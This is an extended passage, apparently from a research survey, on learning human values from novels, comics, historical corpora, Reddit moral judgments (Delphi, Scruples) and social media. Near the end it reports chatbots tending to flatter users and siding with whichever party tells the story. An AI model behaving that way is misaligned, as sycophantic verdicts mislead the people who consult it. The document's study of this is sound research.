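The labels for these two texts also have problems. Frazier and colleagues asked workers to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising, which is closer to a descriptive norm than to an injunctive one. Forging a signature to escape debt is wrong, but few readers of crime fiction would find it surprising. The researchers also discarded sentences on which the workers disagreed, removing 38% of the *Plotto* events and 44% of the science fiction ones. The scores therefore provide little information about the contested cases, where a system would most need help.

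A follow-up study suggests that judging conduct is easier than identifying the value at stake. In *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2022) labelled 772 panels of the comic with one of 13 principles, such as patience, politeness or cleanliness. Their best model's first choice matched the label 32% of the time. People who read descriptions of 13 of the panels ranked the labelled principle first only about one time in six or seven, and none of the 25 who ranked principles for the cleanliness panel put cleanliness first. Perhaps the labels were poor, or one panel can reasonably illustrate several principles. Either way, the disagreement is a problem for value inference as Liscio and colleagues describe it, because the first step is to identify which values are involved.

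Frazier and colleagues say that their models learned Western, and specifically American, norms. The training sentences came from a magazine for American children, and American workers labeled the other texts. They suggest finding similar material from other cultures and retraining. That would work where such material exists, but comics that sort conduct so neatly into good and bad are rare. The researchers also warn that someone could swap the good and bad labels to train a model that favors bad conduct.

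### Nine centuries of text

Frazier and colleagues left out more than half of the history of *Goofus & Gallant* because the strip had changed so much since the 1940s. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) focus on this kind of change. They worry about "value lock-in", in which AI systems learn current moral opinions, repeat them to millions of users and so help to fix them in place. A system built this way in 1700 might have defended slavery. Qiu and colleagues want AI systems to learn how moral views change, so that the systems can keep up with those changes or even anticipate them.

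ProgressGym uses 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers, speeches and legal documents, to build language models that stand in for people of each century. For each of the nine centuries, the researchers took two sizes of Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, and continued their pretraining on that century's text. They then trained the resulting 18 models to hold a conversation, using about 3,000 question-and-answer pairs chosen to be free of values and period references.

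A questionnaire on moral dilemmas, values and worldviews gives each model 19 scores. One benchmark tests whether an AI system can track these scores as they change from century to century. Another tests whether it can predict later centuries from earlier ones, and a third simulates an AI and a population that influence each other. The best method scored 7.03 out of 8 on the first benchmark. Extending past trends in a straight line was never the best method. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

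The models may not represent their centuries well. Each started as a modern language model already trained on a large part of the internet. Qiu and colleagues also used another modern model to clean the old texts and translate early English into modern English, which may have modernised the content as well as the language. When asked about God and the King, the thirteenth-century model replied, "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God". A thirteenth-century cleric would probably not have written with such detachment. On some groups of questions, the models for all nine centuries gave very similar answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable, but the models' shared modern origin would also produce similar answers. They acknowledge that the models have limited ability to reflect historical trends.

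The collection is also almost entirely in English, and its mix of sources varies by century. If one century's texts are mostly sermons and a later century's are mostly court rulings, religion will seem to decline even if nobody's beliefs changed.

Qiu and colleagues make a more general point about this. Most text that bears on values is a biased sample of what people thought, and no method can get an unbiased estimate from a biased sample without a model of how the sampling happened. A little algebra shows why. Let $\theta$ be the fraction of people who approved of some practice, $q$ the fraction of surviving texts that approve of it, and $r$ the number of texts an average approver left behind for each text left by an average opponent. Then

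$$\frac{q}{1-q} = r \cdot \frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$$

Suppose that 80% of the surviving eighteenth-century texts that discuss flogging sailors favour it. If supporters and opponents left the same number of texts per person, 80% of people supported flogging. But officers wrote memoirs, and many sailors could not write. If supporters left four times as many texts per person as opponents, support was 50%, and if they left 16 times as many, it was 20%. More texts from the same archives would improve the estimate of $q$ but not of $r$, just as watching the midnight scroller for more nights did not show why they scrolled. Estimating $r$ requires other evidence, such as literacy rates or what sailors said in court.

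### What books are evidence of

The main advantage of a book over a log of behaviour is that it can give people's reasons. A novelist describing Armstrong and Mindermann's poker game could tell us whether Alice wanted the money or wanted to flatter Bob. Riedl lists this as one reason stories are easier to learn from than demonstrations.

Novelists invent their characters' thoughts. These thoughts are useful evidence of how novelists believe people's motives work and of what readers found believable, but they aren't observations of anyone's mind. Diaries and letters are closer to direct observation, though their writers had reasons to present themselves well.

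Books also follow actions through to their consequences, often over many years, and show how other people react. In fiction, the author chooses the consequences. When a thief in a Victorian novel ends up in prison, that is good evidence of an injunctive norm, meaning what the author, the publisher or the public thought should happen to thieves. A system that treated the ending as a fact about what happened to real thieves would greatly overestimate their chance of getting caught.

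Fiction contains far more conflict than life does. The theory behind *Plotto* was that "Purpose, opposed by obstacle, yields conflict", and few people would read a book in which every character keeps every promise. Riedl similarly points out that a news report of a bank robbery describes what was unusual about it, so a system trained on a thousand such reports may never learn what most robberies have in common.

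Readers partly correct for this by inferring what is normal from what a story treats as strange. If a guest's arrival in pyjamas is presented as remarkable, guests presumably don't usually do that. Language models may well learn to make the same inference, since it helps them predict how the other guests will react, but a program that only counts events cannot make it. For ordinary conduct, Riedl recommends commissioning stories about typical situations or using children's books about events such as a first visit to the doctor.

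Russell's complaint about kings and princes concerns the people in the books, but the people who wrote them were also a narrow group. For most of history an author had to be literate, have time to write and find somebody willing to pay for copies, so a servant's thoughts in an old novel are usually what an employer imagined them to be.

Old books also contain old prejudices. Frazier and colleagues removed overtly racist or misogynistic plot events from *Plotto* before using it, which cut the collection from 1,462 events to 900, a loss of 38%. This is a rough measure of prejudice in old books, since it depends on the researchers' judgment and comes from a single book, whose author was listing common events in popular fiction rather than giving opinions. Still, a publisher in 1928 was willing to sell these ideas to working writers.

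Removing such passages keeps a model from learning to imitate them, but the remaining 900 events then wrongly suggest that popular fiction in 1928 had no overt racism. Removal would also delete much of the evidence needed by a system that is supposed to learn how moral views have changed, as Qiu and colleagues intend. It might be better to keep the passages and label them with their date and with what later readers thought of them.

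### Whether reading changes what a model does

A model trained on many novels may be good at predicting what people approve of without acting on those predictions. Several recent studies and proposals concern whether training on the right texts would also change how a model behaves.

In the most direct test, *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to make a small version of Llama more compassionate towards animals, a value that developers seldom train for. They trained it on about 3,000 documents that another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had written in the style of institutional reports. The documents present concern for animals as something that competent institutions take into account, without ever saying that anyone ought to care about animals. They also claim research has found that helpful and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human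 creatures. For comparison, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained another copy of Llama on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

On a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, the model trained on documents scored 77% and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40%. In a separate comparison, a model trained on the animal documents showed more compassion towards people than one trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned human welfare.

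The advantage faded as Brazilek and Tidmarsh continued training both models on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 samples the scores were 48% and 42%, and after 5,000 they were 52.2% and 51.7%, too close to tell apart. Commercial developers use far more instruction data than this, though they could also use far more documents.

Even the initial 37-point gap is hard to interpret. The documents gave the model about 27 times as much relevant text to learn from as the answers did, which may explain much of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also graded the test, and documents it had written led to higher scores than documents by two other models. It may write such documents better, or it may give higher grades to answers that resemble its own prose. The test also measures only what a model writes about animals when asked, not how it acts.

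*Alignment Pretraining*, an earlier paper by Tice and colleagues (2025) that Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite, found a more durable effect. Documents describing AI systems as well behaved or badly behaved made models behave accordingly, and the effect survived later training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of training explains the difference, because Tice and colleagues added their documents before training the model to be an assistant, while they started with a finished assistant. Nobody has yet properly tested this explanation, which would mean that early training data matters more than later data.

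A story can also affect a model after training, by being part of the conversation. In *Bad company corrupts good morals*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that long exposure to hostile narratives can worsen language models' moral judgments.

Results like these make the values of current models look shallow. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) blame the usual practice of building a capable model first and trying to give it values afterward. They propose building in values from the first word of pretraining by rewriting the training text as the experiences of a single narrator. For example, the text of *Moby Dick* would follow an introduction by someone who says they are reading it today. Other passages would become conversations with a teacher or a kindly grandfather, and simple lessons about honesty would come before hard dilemmas in medicine or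 law. Aydin and colleagues hope that knowledge and values learned together would be difficult to separate later.

Aydin and colleagues report no experiments, so their proposal is a hypothesis, although Tice and colleagues' result gives it some support. No team of people could rewrite that much text, so Aydin and colleagues would have an existing language model do it. If the narrator remarks that Captain Ahab's thirst for revenge is destroying his crew, the remark comes from that model and not from Melville. The new model would therefore inherit values that the old one got from preference training, whose data can have biases that auditors need to look for. The commentary on nine centuries of literature would also reflect the moral opinions of the 2020s, which is close to the lock-in that Qiu and colleagues fear.

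*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, October 2026) took moral dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, thought that a model that learned to argue well about such dilemmas might also learn to judge well.

A large model extracted 185 dilemmas and wrote each one as a set of logical statements describing the situation and two duties. A program then kept the 156 dilemmas in which a person could fulfil either duty but not both. A small model, Gemma 4 with about 4 billion effective parameters, argued each dilemma from five ethical standpoints, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics of duty. It wrote eight arguments at a time and judged them in pairs, and training reinforced the arguments that won. On a separate set of arguments written by people, the small model agreed with human raters 78.5%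 of the time when it gave a consistent verdict.

The training made the model much more decisive. It used "must" and "should" more and wrote fewer concessions. On ambiguous dilemmas, swapping the order of the two options changed its verdict 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% after. When people sought advice, it avoided a direct answer in 25.5% of replies before training and 6.2% after.

Training made the model more confident without improving its judgment, which is a bad combination in an adviser. When the researchers presented a conflict from each party's point of view in turn, the model still sided with whoever was telling the story about 44% of the time, almost the same as before. It accepted the assumptions in people's questions slightly more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%), and its accuracy at picking the right moral for a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Checking only whether its verdicts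 were consistent would have made the training look successful.

The novels contributed little to the change in style. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues repeated the training with dilemmas generated by a model, and most of the change appeared again at nearly full strength. They conclude that the style came from the reward for winning arguments and not from the literature. The version trained on generated dilemmas sided with the storyteller 4.6 points more often, which might be slight evidence in favour of the novels. But the researchers trained each version only once, so the difference could also be due to chance.

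These results are evidence against the idea that rewarding a model for good arguments improves its judgment, at least in a small model. They are much weaker evidence on whether novels can teach values, because the procedure removed most of what makes a novel informative. In *Les Misérables*, a bishop tells the police that the silver Jean Valjean stole from him was a gift, and the rest of the book shows how this affects Valjean. The training used the conflict between duties but left out how the characters resolved it and what happened afterward. A fairer test would have the model predict what the characters do and how others react, and then measure whether the model's own choices change.

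## Online communities that judge everyday conduct

On r/AmItheAsshole, a community on the discussion site Reddit, people describe quarrels they say they had with a relative, partner, friend or colleague, and strangers say who was in the wrong and why. The reactions come from many readers, whereas a novelist decides how others react to a character. They are close to the evidence Russell had in mind, because they record what people think of one another's conduct. They also cover small matters that seldom reach a court or a newspaper, such as refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school.

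### How a thread becomes a training label

Anyone who replies directly to a post is supposed to choose a label and explain the choice. Members then vote the replies up or down. After some time, the label of the highest-voted reply becomes the community's verdict.

For *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, Botzer, Gu and Weninger (2021) collected 1,260,818 of these judgments from 7,500 posts with at least 50 comments each.

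| Label | Who was at fault | Judgments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not the asshole | Someone else | 717,006 | 57% |
| You're the asshole | The poster | 372,850 | 30% |
| No assholes here | Nobody | 91,903 | 7% |
| Everyone sucks here | Everybody | 79,059 | 6% |

A fifth label asks the poster for more information. Botzer and colleagues left those replies out, as most researchers do.

Researchers have to simplify this record to train a model on it. Botzer and colleagues merged the four labels into two, according to whether the poster was at fault, so their data no longer shows whether the other party did anything wrong. *Morality in The Mundane* (2022) drops the "nobody" and "everybody" verdicts. It also keeps only replies that scored above 100 and came from members who had written winning replies before, which leaves 120,760 out of about 3.7 million. A model trained on that selection learns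 from the community's most successful commenters, who may be unusually good at judging conduct or at predicting which replies other members will like.

Much more disappears when a dataset keeps only one verdict per thread. Suppose that 95 of 100 commenters clear a woman who left her sister's wedding early with a migraine, and 55 of 100 clear a man who left his brother's wedding early because his ex-wife had arrived. Both threads get the label "not the asshole". A classifier typically learns by minimising

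$$L(q) = -p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model gives to "not the asshole", and $p$ is the share of the training labels for that post that agree. The loss is lowest when $q = p$. If the dataset keeps every reply, the best answers are 0.95 for the woman and 0.55 for the man. If it keeps only the winning label, $p$ is 1 for both, and training pushes the model towards certainty about both. The 45 people who thought the man was wrong have no effect on it. The model may recover some doubt if similar threads went the other way, but it can't tell a close vote from a landslide in any one of them.

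The winning label may not be the majority's, because members vote on replies and may upvote one for being funny. Botzer and colleagues also warn that Reddit votes depend on the order of events, so a reply that gets ahead early may stay ahead.

### Scruples, Social Chemistry and Delphi

Researchers turned this material into three widely used resources around 2020 and 2021. The computer scientist Yejin Choi worked on all of them.

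Scruples pairs about 32,000 dilemmas from the subreddit with 625,000 community judgments, roughly 20 per dilemma. In a second part, annotators read descriptions of two actions and picked the less ethical one.

Social Chemistry takes many of its situations from Reddit, but its moral judgments come from paid online workers. The 104,000 situations were drawn from two subreddits (r/AmItheAsshole and one for confessions), a collection of short stories and the advice column *Dear Abby*. The workers read each situation and wrote rules of thumb about it, such as that it's rude to run the blender at 5am.

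The Delphi system gives a short moral judgment on any action a user types in. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021) built it from an 11-billion-parameter language model that some of them had earlier helped train on common-sense questions. They trained this model further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million examples drawn from Social Chemistry, Scruples and three other datasets.

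Many of the Norm Bank's 1.7 million examples restate the same judgments. By the researchers' own counts, 87% of the examples came from Social Chemistry, which has about 292,000 rules of thumb. For example, the researchers used the rule "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" as one example to agree with, and its negation ("It's wrong to turn down trips…") as another to disagree with. They also turned actions into questions and presented them with and without the surrounding situation. These variations help a model handle different phrasings but add no new human judgments.

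Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was 92.8% accurate on examples it had not seen, while OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 60.2% when given no examples and 82.8% when given 30. The 92.8% appears to be an average of two scores, 91.2% and 94.3%, for how often workers found Delphi's written answers plausible. On a stricter test, classifying conduct as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, Delphi matched the label 80.4% of the time. Always giving the most common label would have scored 40.6%.

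Delphi was good at adjusting its judgments to context. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It scored 88.7% on 259 new situations that the researchers wrote to test this ability, while GPT-3's best score was 75.4%.

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021, and the public soon found its weaknesses. The magazine Dazed reported that Delphi rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a Black woman, and genocide as acceptable "if it makes everybody happy". According to an article for the Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation, Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Within days the website carried a disclaimer.

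Jiang and colleagues list similar failures themselves. Delphi rated practising drums as okay at 12:15pm but rude at 12:30pm, and torturing a cat as okay "if others don't see it". These errors seem to come from the model rather than from opinions that anyone in the crowd held. It had probably learned that phrases such as "if it creates jobs" usually accompany acceptable conduct, and so gave the phrase more weight than the genocide it was attached to.

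Other errors probably did come from people. The researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people and checked whether Delphi agreed that each group had each right. It disagreed in 1.3% of cases overall, but in 6.1% of cases about groups defined by social class, such as poor or homeless people. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the disagreements may therefore have come from confusing how the world is with how people think it should be.

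### Whether Delphi turned opinions into verdicts

Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi as descriptive, meaning that it models what people believe about right and wrong. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) object to the whole project, arguing that a system that answers "it's wrong" tells its user how to behave, whatever its builders intended.

Talat and colleagues also deny that average opinion could ever amount to ethics, because moral views change when people argue against the accepted view, and an average of existing opinions leaves out those arguments. Disagreement among annotators is useful in a survey, but a system that must give one answer has to override it. The researchers add that the data mixes morality with other things. Delphi's answers included that it is "bad" for someone with a soy allergy to drink soy milk, which is a medical matter, and that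 Mormons should not drink coffee, which is a religious one.

Jiang and colleagues answered Talat and colleagues in a 2022 revision of their paper. They compared Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has collected moral opinions around the world since 1981 without endorsing them. They also argued that contradictory starting points are normal in ethics. The philosopher John Rawls thought people should revise their judgments of particular cases and their general principles in light of each other until the two fit.

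Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) reply to critics in more general terms in the later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They describe Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgments of American participants, most of them educated and white. They defend learning from examples because written rules conflict in real situations, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings. They also argue that researchers who write the rules put more of their own morality into the system than researchers who collect other people's judgments. But they accept that a crowd can share a prejudice, and say Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions.

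One proposed remedy is to add explicit moral rules. An experimental hybrid program combines Delphi's judgments with principles such as "do not kill", taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert, and looks for the largest consistent set. This raised accuracy by 3.7% on difficult questions from the public but lowered it by 2.0% on ordinary ones.

The comparison with a survey seems only partly right. The World Values Survey reports what percentage of people in a country hold a view, whereas Delphi's output was "it's rude", with no indication of who thought so or how many disagreed. An output such as "about 70% of the American workers we asked would call this rude" would have removed most of the objection. The hybrid has a different problem, because somebody has to choose Gert's principles over another philosopher's, which brings back the researchers' discretion that learning from a crowd was meant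 to reduce. This may well be the right tradeoff, since the alternative is to inherit the crowd's mistakes, but the choice of principles is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

### Testing the crowd as a witness

To be evidence of shared norms, verdicts should depend on what the poster did, not on who the poster is. Several studies, including one by Botzer and colleagues, found that the community blames men more often than women.

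*Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales, 2024) found the same raw difference in 33,421 posts that gave the poster's age and gender. The odds of being blamed were 2.21 times as high for men, which works out at about 31% of men's posts and 17% of women's. This may be because men are more willing to post stories in which they behaved badly, rather than because commenters treat them more harshly.

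To separate these explanations, Betti and colleagues paired each man's story with a similar one by a woman. A language model turned each story into a list of numbers, so that similar stories had similar lists. A pair also had to share a topic, and the two authors had to be within five years of each other in age. The effect of gender is then the average difference within pairs,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(Y_i^{\text{man}} - Y_i^{\text{woman}}\right)$$

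where $N$ is the number of pairs and $Y$ is 1 if the community blamed the author and 0 if it did not.

With the strictest matching, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Looser matching gave 699 pairs, in which the community blamed men 6 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 2 to 10). Betti and colleagues suspected that some of these pairs were poor matches, so they had people read 100 of them. The gap was 3 points in the 63 pairs that readers found similar and 30 points in the rest. They conclude that the bias mostly disappears when the stories are alike, although posts about friendship and relationships may be an exception.

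The raw comparison shows whether men who post get more blame, while the matched one estimates whether a man would get more blame for the same story, so both findings can be true. But the matched study's title overstates the result. For the 63 similar pairs, the confidence interval runs from −10 to 16 points, which includes both no bias and a bias as large as the raw gap. The 699 pairs are better evidence that the bias is smaller than the raw gap, but they cover only 6% of the men's posts.

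Commenters seem to be slightly more lenient towards posters like themselves. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, analysed 126,716 comments by people who had given their age and gender in their own posts. Commenters were 3.18 points more likely to clear a poster of their own gender, after the researchers controlled for the post's topic and for how lenient men and women are in general. The figure was 5.4 points when the other person in the quarrel was of the opposite gender. Commenters were also somewhat more lenient towards posters close to their own age. These are correlations, and they might reflect shared experience as much as loyalty.

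The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Women wrote 81% of the comments that Hou and colleagues analysed, so women who post are judged mostly by their own gender, while men are judged mostly by the other. If the 3.18 points apply equally to both genders, this gives women an advantage of about 2 points. That is too small for Betti and colleagues to have detected in 63 pairs, and far too small to explain the raw gap of about 14 points, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in the stories. A model trained on the verdicts could still wrongly learn to treat being a man as a reason for blame, because male authorship predicts blame in the data whether or not the commenters are prejudiced.

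Commenters can also influence one another. Chen, Shin and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment with 2,159 people (*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, 2026). Each participant read two dilemmas from the subreddit and gave a verdict and a confidence rating for each. Some then saw what share of Reddit users agreed with them, some saw how certain each side had sounded, some saw both, and a control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then answered again.

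Seeing the split, without any arguments, weakened 15.9% of responses, meaning that the participant changed the verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% in the control group. It also made participants more confident in 25.9% of the responses where confidence had room to rise, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

When participants saw both how other people's opinions were split and how certain those people were, they were more likely to keep their own view if those who agreed with them were more confident. The confidence of those who disagreed had no clear effect. Chen and colleagues point out that this could help a minority resist pressure, or keep people attached to a mistake.

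The participants saw tidy percentages, and a Reddit user sees a page of comments, so the size of the effect may differ. But Reddit users can often read earlier replies before writing their own, which means that the judgments in a thread are not independent. A standard formula shows how much this could matter. If any two judgments in a thread have a correlation of $\rho$ because of such influence, then $n$ judgments carry about as much information as

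$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The average thread in Botzer and colleagues' data has 168 judgments. Nobody has measured $\rho$ for these threads, but if it were just 0.05, those 168 judgments would be worth about 18.

### Language models compared with the crowd

Delphi's builders chose the labels it learned from. Today's chatbots are pretrained on large amounts of Reddit text, and people ask them for the same kind of advice. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared ten models with the community on 1,618 dilemmas from the second half of 2024, using every commenter's judgment and not just the winning verdict. To stop the models from recognising the source, they had GPT-4o-mini, one of the ten, retell each dilemma in neutral language, and used only the 7.2% of retellings that it never identified as coming from the subreddit.

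They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgments of it, about 32 on average, and compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share. If 60% of the human verdicts and 85% of the model's were "acceptable", the difference was 0.25. OpenAI's models, the best of those tested singly, also averaged 0.25. A panel of several models did slightly better, at 0.22. The models agreed with the commenters when nearly all the commenters agreed with each other, but when commenters split almost evenly, the difference rose to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models, which usually answered "acceptable".

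Part of this pattern is arithmetic. A judge who always sides with the majority will differ from the crowd by 0.05 when the crowd splits 95 to 5, and by 0.45 when it splits 55 to 45. A thoughtful person who gave the same answer each of the 32 times they were asked a question would also score badly on the contested cases. So the result doesn't show that models reason worse about hard dilemmas. It is still a concern when many people consult the same chatbot, because most of them may hear the same side of a contested quarrel, whereas a million people asking their own friends would hear both.

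Russo and colleagues also compared the values that people and models gave as reasons. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of the people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the people's. Software extracted these values from the text, so some of the difference may reflect people's more varied wording.

The narrowness can be at least partly fixed. When the researchers prompted models with sets of values that people tend to mention on the topic, the match with human verdicts improved by 64.3%. A developer could do the same for any community whose reasons are on record, though someone would still have to choose the community.

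### When only one party tells the story

Commenters hear about a quarrel from only one of the people in it. If a poster complains that his sister threw a plate, she can't explain that he had just missed their mother's birthday for the third time. Posters choose what to include, and many presumably hope to hear that they were right. Botzer and colleagues noticed that posts with favourable verdicts often present the poster as vulnerable and someone else as intending harm. Such a verdict is good evidence that people condemn the other person's conduct as described, but weak evidence of what happened or of what the same people would say after hearing the other person's account.

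A chatbot is in the same position when a user complains to it about a partner. Using 2,939 posts from early 2025, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) found in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* that how the user tells the story matters a great deal. They had a model rewrite each post in several ways without changing the underlying conflict, then compared four other models' verdicts on the original and rewritten versions. On a smaller sample, they kept the posts unchanged and varied the instructions.

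| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (same prompt, three runs) | 8.3% |
| Trivial details | 7.5% |
| One persuasive remark, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 10.8% |
| Retelling the story from a different point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Giving the story with no instructions | 55.0% |

Changing trivial details made no more difference than running the same prompt again. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the subreddit's jargon, changed about a quarter of the verdicts. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because a narrator's tone can be a clue to how they behaved. Changes caused by putting the explanation before the verdict are harder to justify.

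In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. But when the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. On average, this kind of self-defence slightly increased blame, so the models weren't simply agreeing with the narrator.

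The models put the fault on the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when structured instructions asked for a verdict. When they saw only the story, as they would in an ordinary conversation, this fell to 9.2%, and they mostly offered support and practical advice. This may be partly because they learned from user ratings to flatter. A benchmark that demands a verdict could therefore misrepresent what models tell users.

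The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent. In the same study, models that reason at length before answering were not much better. They changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also cite an experiment in which researchers gave models opposing accounts of the same conflicts from the subreddit. In nearly half of the cases, the models gave both sides a verdict in their favor.

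## Social media posts and who writes them

Commenters on r/AmItheAsshole state a verdict, which researchers can copy straight into a dataset, but most social media posts don't include one. When someone complains about a cancelled train or praises their grandmother's cooking, a reader has to infer what value, if any, lies behind it. Software can now attempt this for millions of posts, but people often disagree about which values a post expresses. A small share of users also write most of the posts, so even a perfect reading of every post would give a distorted picture of what the population values.

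### Detecting values in a post

Most value detectors use Schwartz's list, in its ten-value or 19-value version. Some are classifiers trained on thousands of sentences that people have labelled. Others are general language models that receive the list in a prompt. The prompt in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), for example, is in Russian and names the ten values without defining them. The model must pick the three that best fit a text, rank them, and give a short reason. It has to identify the value the situation expresses, whether or not the conduct is acceptable.

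Value labels mean different things in different systems. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) mark each of the 19 values as present or absent in each sentence, and a value counts as present whether the sentence describes it as achieved or blocked. "The streets are safe again" and "nobody is safe on these streets" would both count as societal security. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o score each value from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 6 (strongly expressed), so a post that mocks tradition and a post about the weather both score 0 for tradition. Neither system records when a writer opposes a value.

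Researchers usually grade yes-or-no detectors with the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the detector's labels that match the human ones, and $R$ is the share of the human labels that the detector finds. Yeste and Rosso average this over the 19 values, so that rare values count as much as common ones. Their classifier, trained on nearly 45,000 sentences, scored 0.29. Qwen2.5-72B, a general model that saw definitions of the values but no labelled examples, scored 0.24. A detector would score 0.29 on a value if 29% of its labels were right and it found 29% of the cases.

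These scores are low partly because about half of the sentences express no value, and some values are rare, with humility appearing in only 0.24% of sentences. Broad groups of values are easier to detect. In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026), Yeste and Rosso report 0.58 for the easiest pair, growth and self-protection. Both papers use single English sentences from a standard benchmark rather than social media posts, so the scores are only a rough guide to how well such software detects values in posts.

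Much of the difficulty is that there may be no agreed answer about which values a post expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) took 5,211 posts from the X (formerly Twitter) feeds of 281 Americans and had 1,079 people rate 30 posts each on all 19 values. The raters first had to pass a short training course on what the values mean. Everyone who read a post saying that not all disabilities are visible thought it expressed concern for equality, and nobody thought it expressed tradition, but they disagreed substantially about humility.

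The researchers measured how closely two sets of ratings agreed on the order of the 19 values, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship.

| Compared with one reader's ratings | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without training on the ratings | 0.165 |
| Another reader | 0.201 |
| The average of the other readers | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o, trained on the 600 posts with most agreement | 0.294 |
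| The trained model, adjusted to that reader | 0.334 |

The adjustment in the last row used each reader's answers to 25 extra questions about posts that tend to divide people.

The figure of 0.201 overstates the disagreement. Most ratings are zero, and if two readers each notice one faint value, but different ones, their correlation is about −0.05. Two readers who see no values agree perfectly, but their correlation is undefined, so the researchers had to leave the pair out. Epstein and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the rows and not reading much into any single number.

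Jahanbakhsh and colleagues seem to contradict the first row. In their test, GPT-4o's scores were 0.95 points away from the average rating, while a typical person's were 1.07 points away. But the two papers measure different things. Average error rewards cautious guesses close to what the crowd thinks, while the correlation depends on putting the values in the same order as one particular reader. A model can be good at predicting the average reader and still agree with few actual readers. (The prompts also differed, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better on both measures.)

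Disagreement between readers is partly systematic. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly readers held the value themselves helped to predict whether they saw it in a post, so a label is partly evidence about the reader who supplied it. None of these tests involved asking the people who wrote the posts what they meant. A detector could therefore match readers' labels perfectly and still misclassify a post by an exhausted parent who jokes that sleep is for the weak. Yeste and Rosso warn against treating their labels as evidence that a person holds a value.

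### Ranking a feed by chosen values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used their value scores to let people reorder their own X feeds. Each user gives each value a weight between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more), and the system ranks posts by

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{19} w_k v_k$$

where $w_k$ is the user's weight for value $k$ and $v_k$ is how strongly the post expresses it. Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1 and power a weight of −0.5. A post that scores 6 for caring and 4 for power gets 6 − 2 = 4 points, and ranks below a post that scores 5 for caring and 0 for power.

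In March 2025, the researchers tested whether people could tell a feed ranked by a particular value from X's own feed. A browser extension collected posts from the feeds of 141 Americans, who also filled in a questionnaire about their values. Each participant then saw two unlabelled feeds side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value the participant held strongly, and was asked which contained more of that value. Participants were right 76.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figure was 89.7% for caring but only 47.1% for interpersonal conformity, which means avoiding upsetting others.

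In July 2025, another 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed several.

X's ranking favoured pleasure and novelty, and personally focused values were much stronger in it than socially focused ones. People who could adjust all 19 sliders mostly gave themselves more posts about the welfare of others. The order of their feeds barely correlated with X's order (0.06), and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. The correlation alone can't establish this, since randomly shuffling a feed would also produce a correlation close to zero. The slider settings are better evidence because they show what people asked for.

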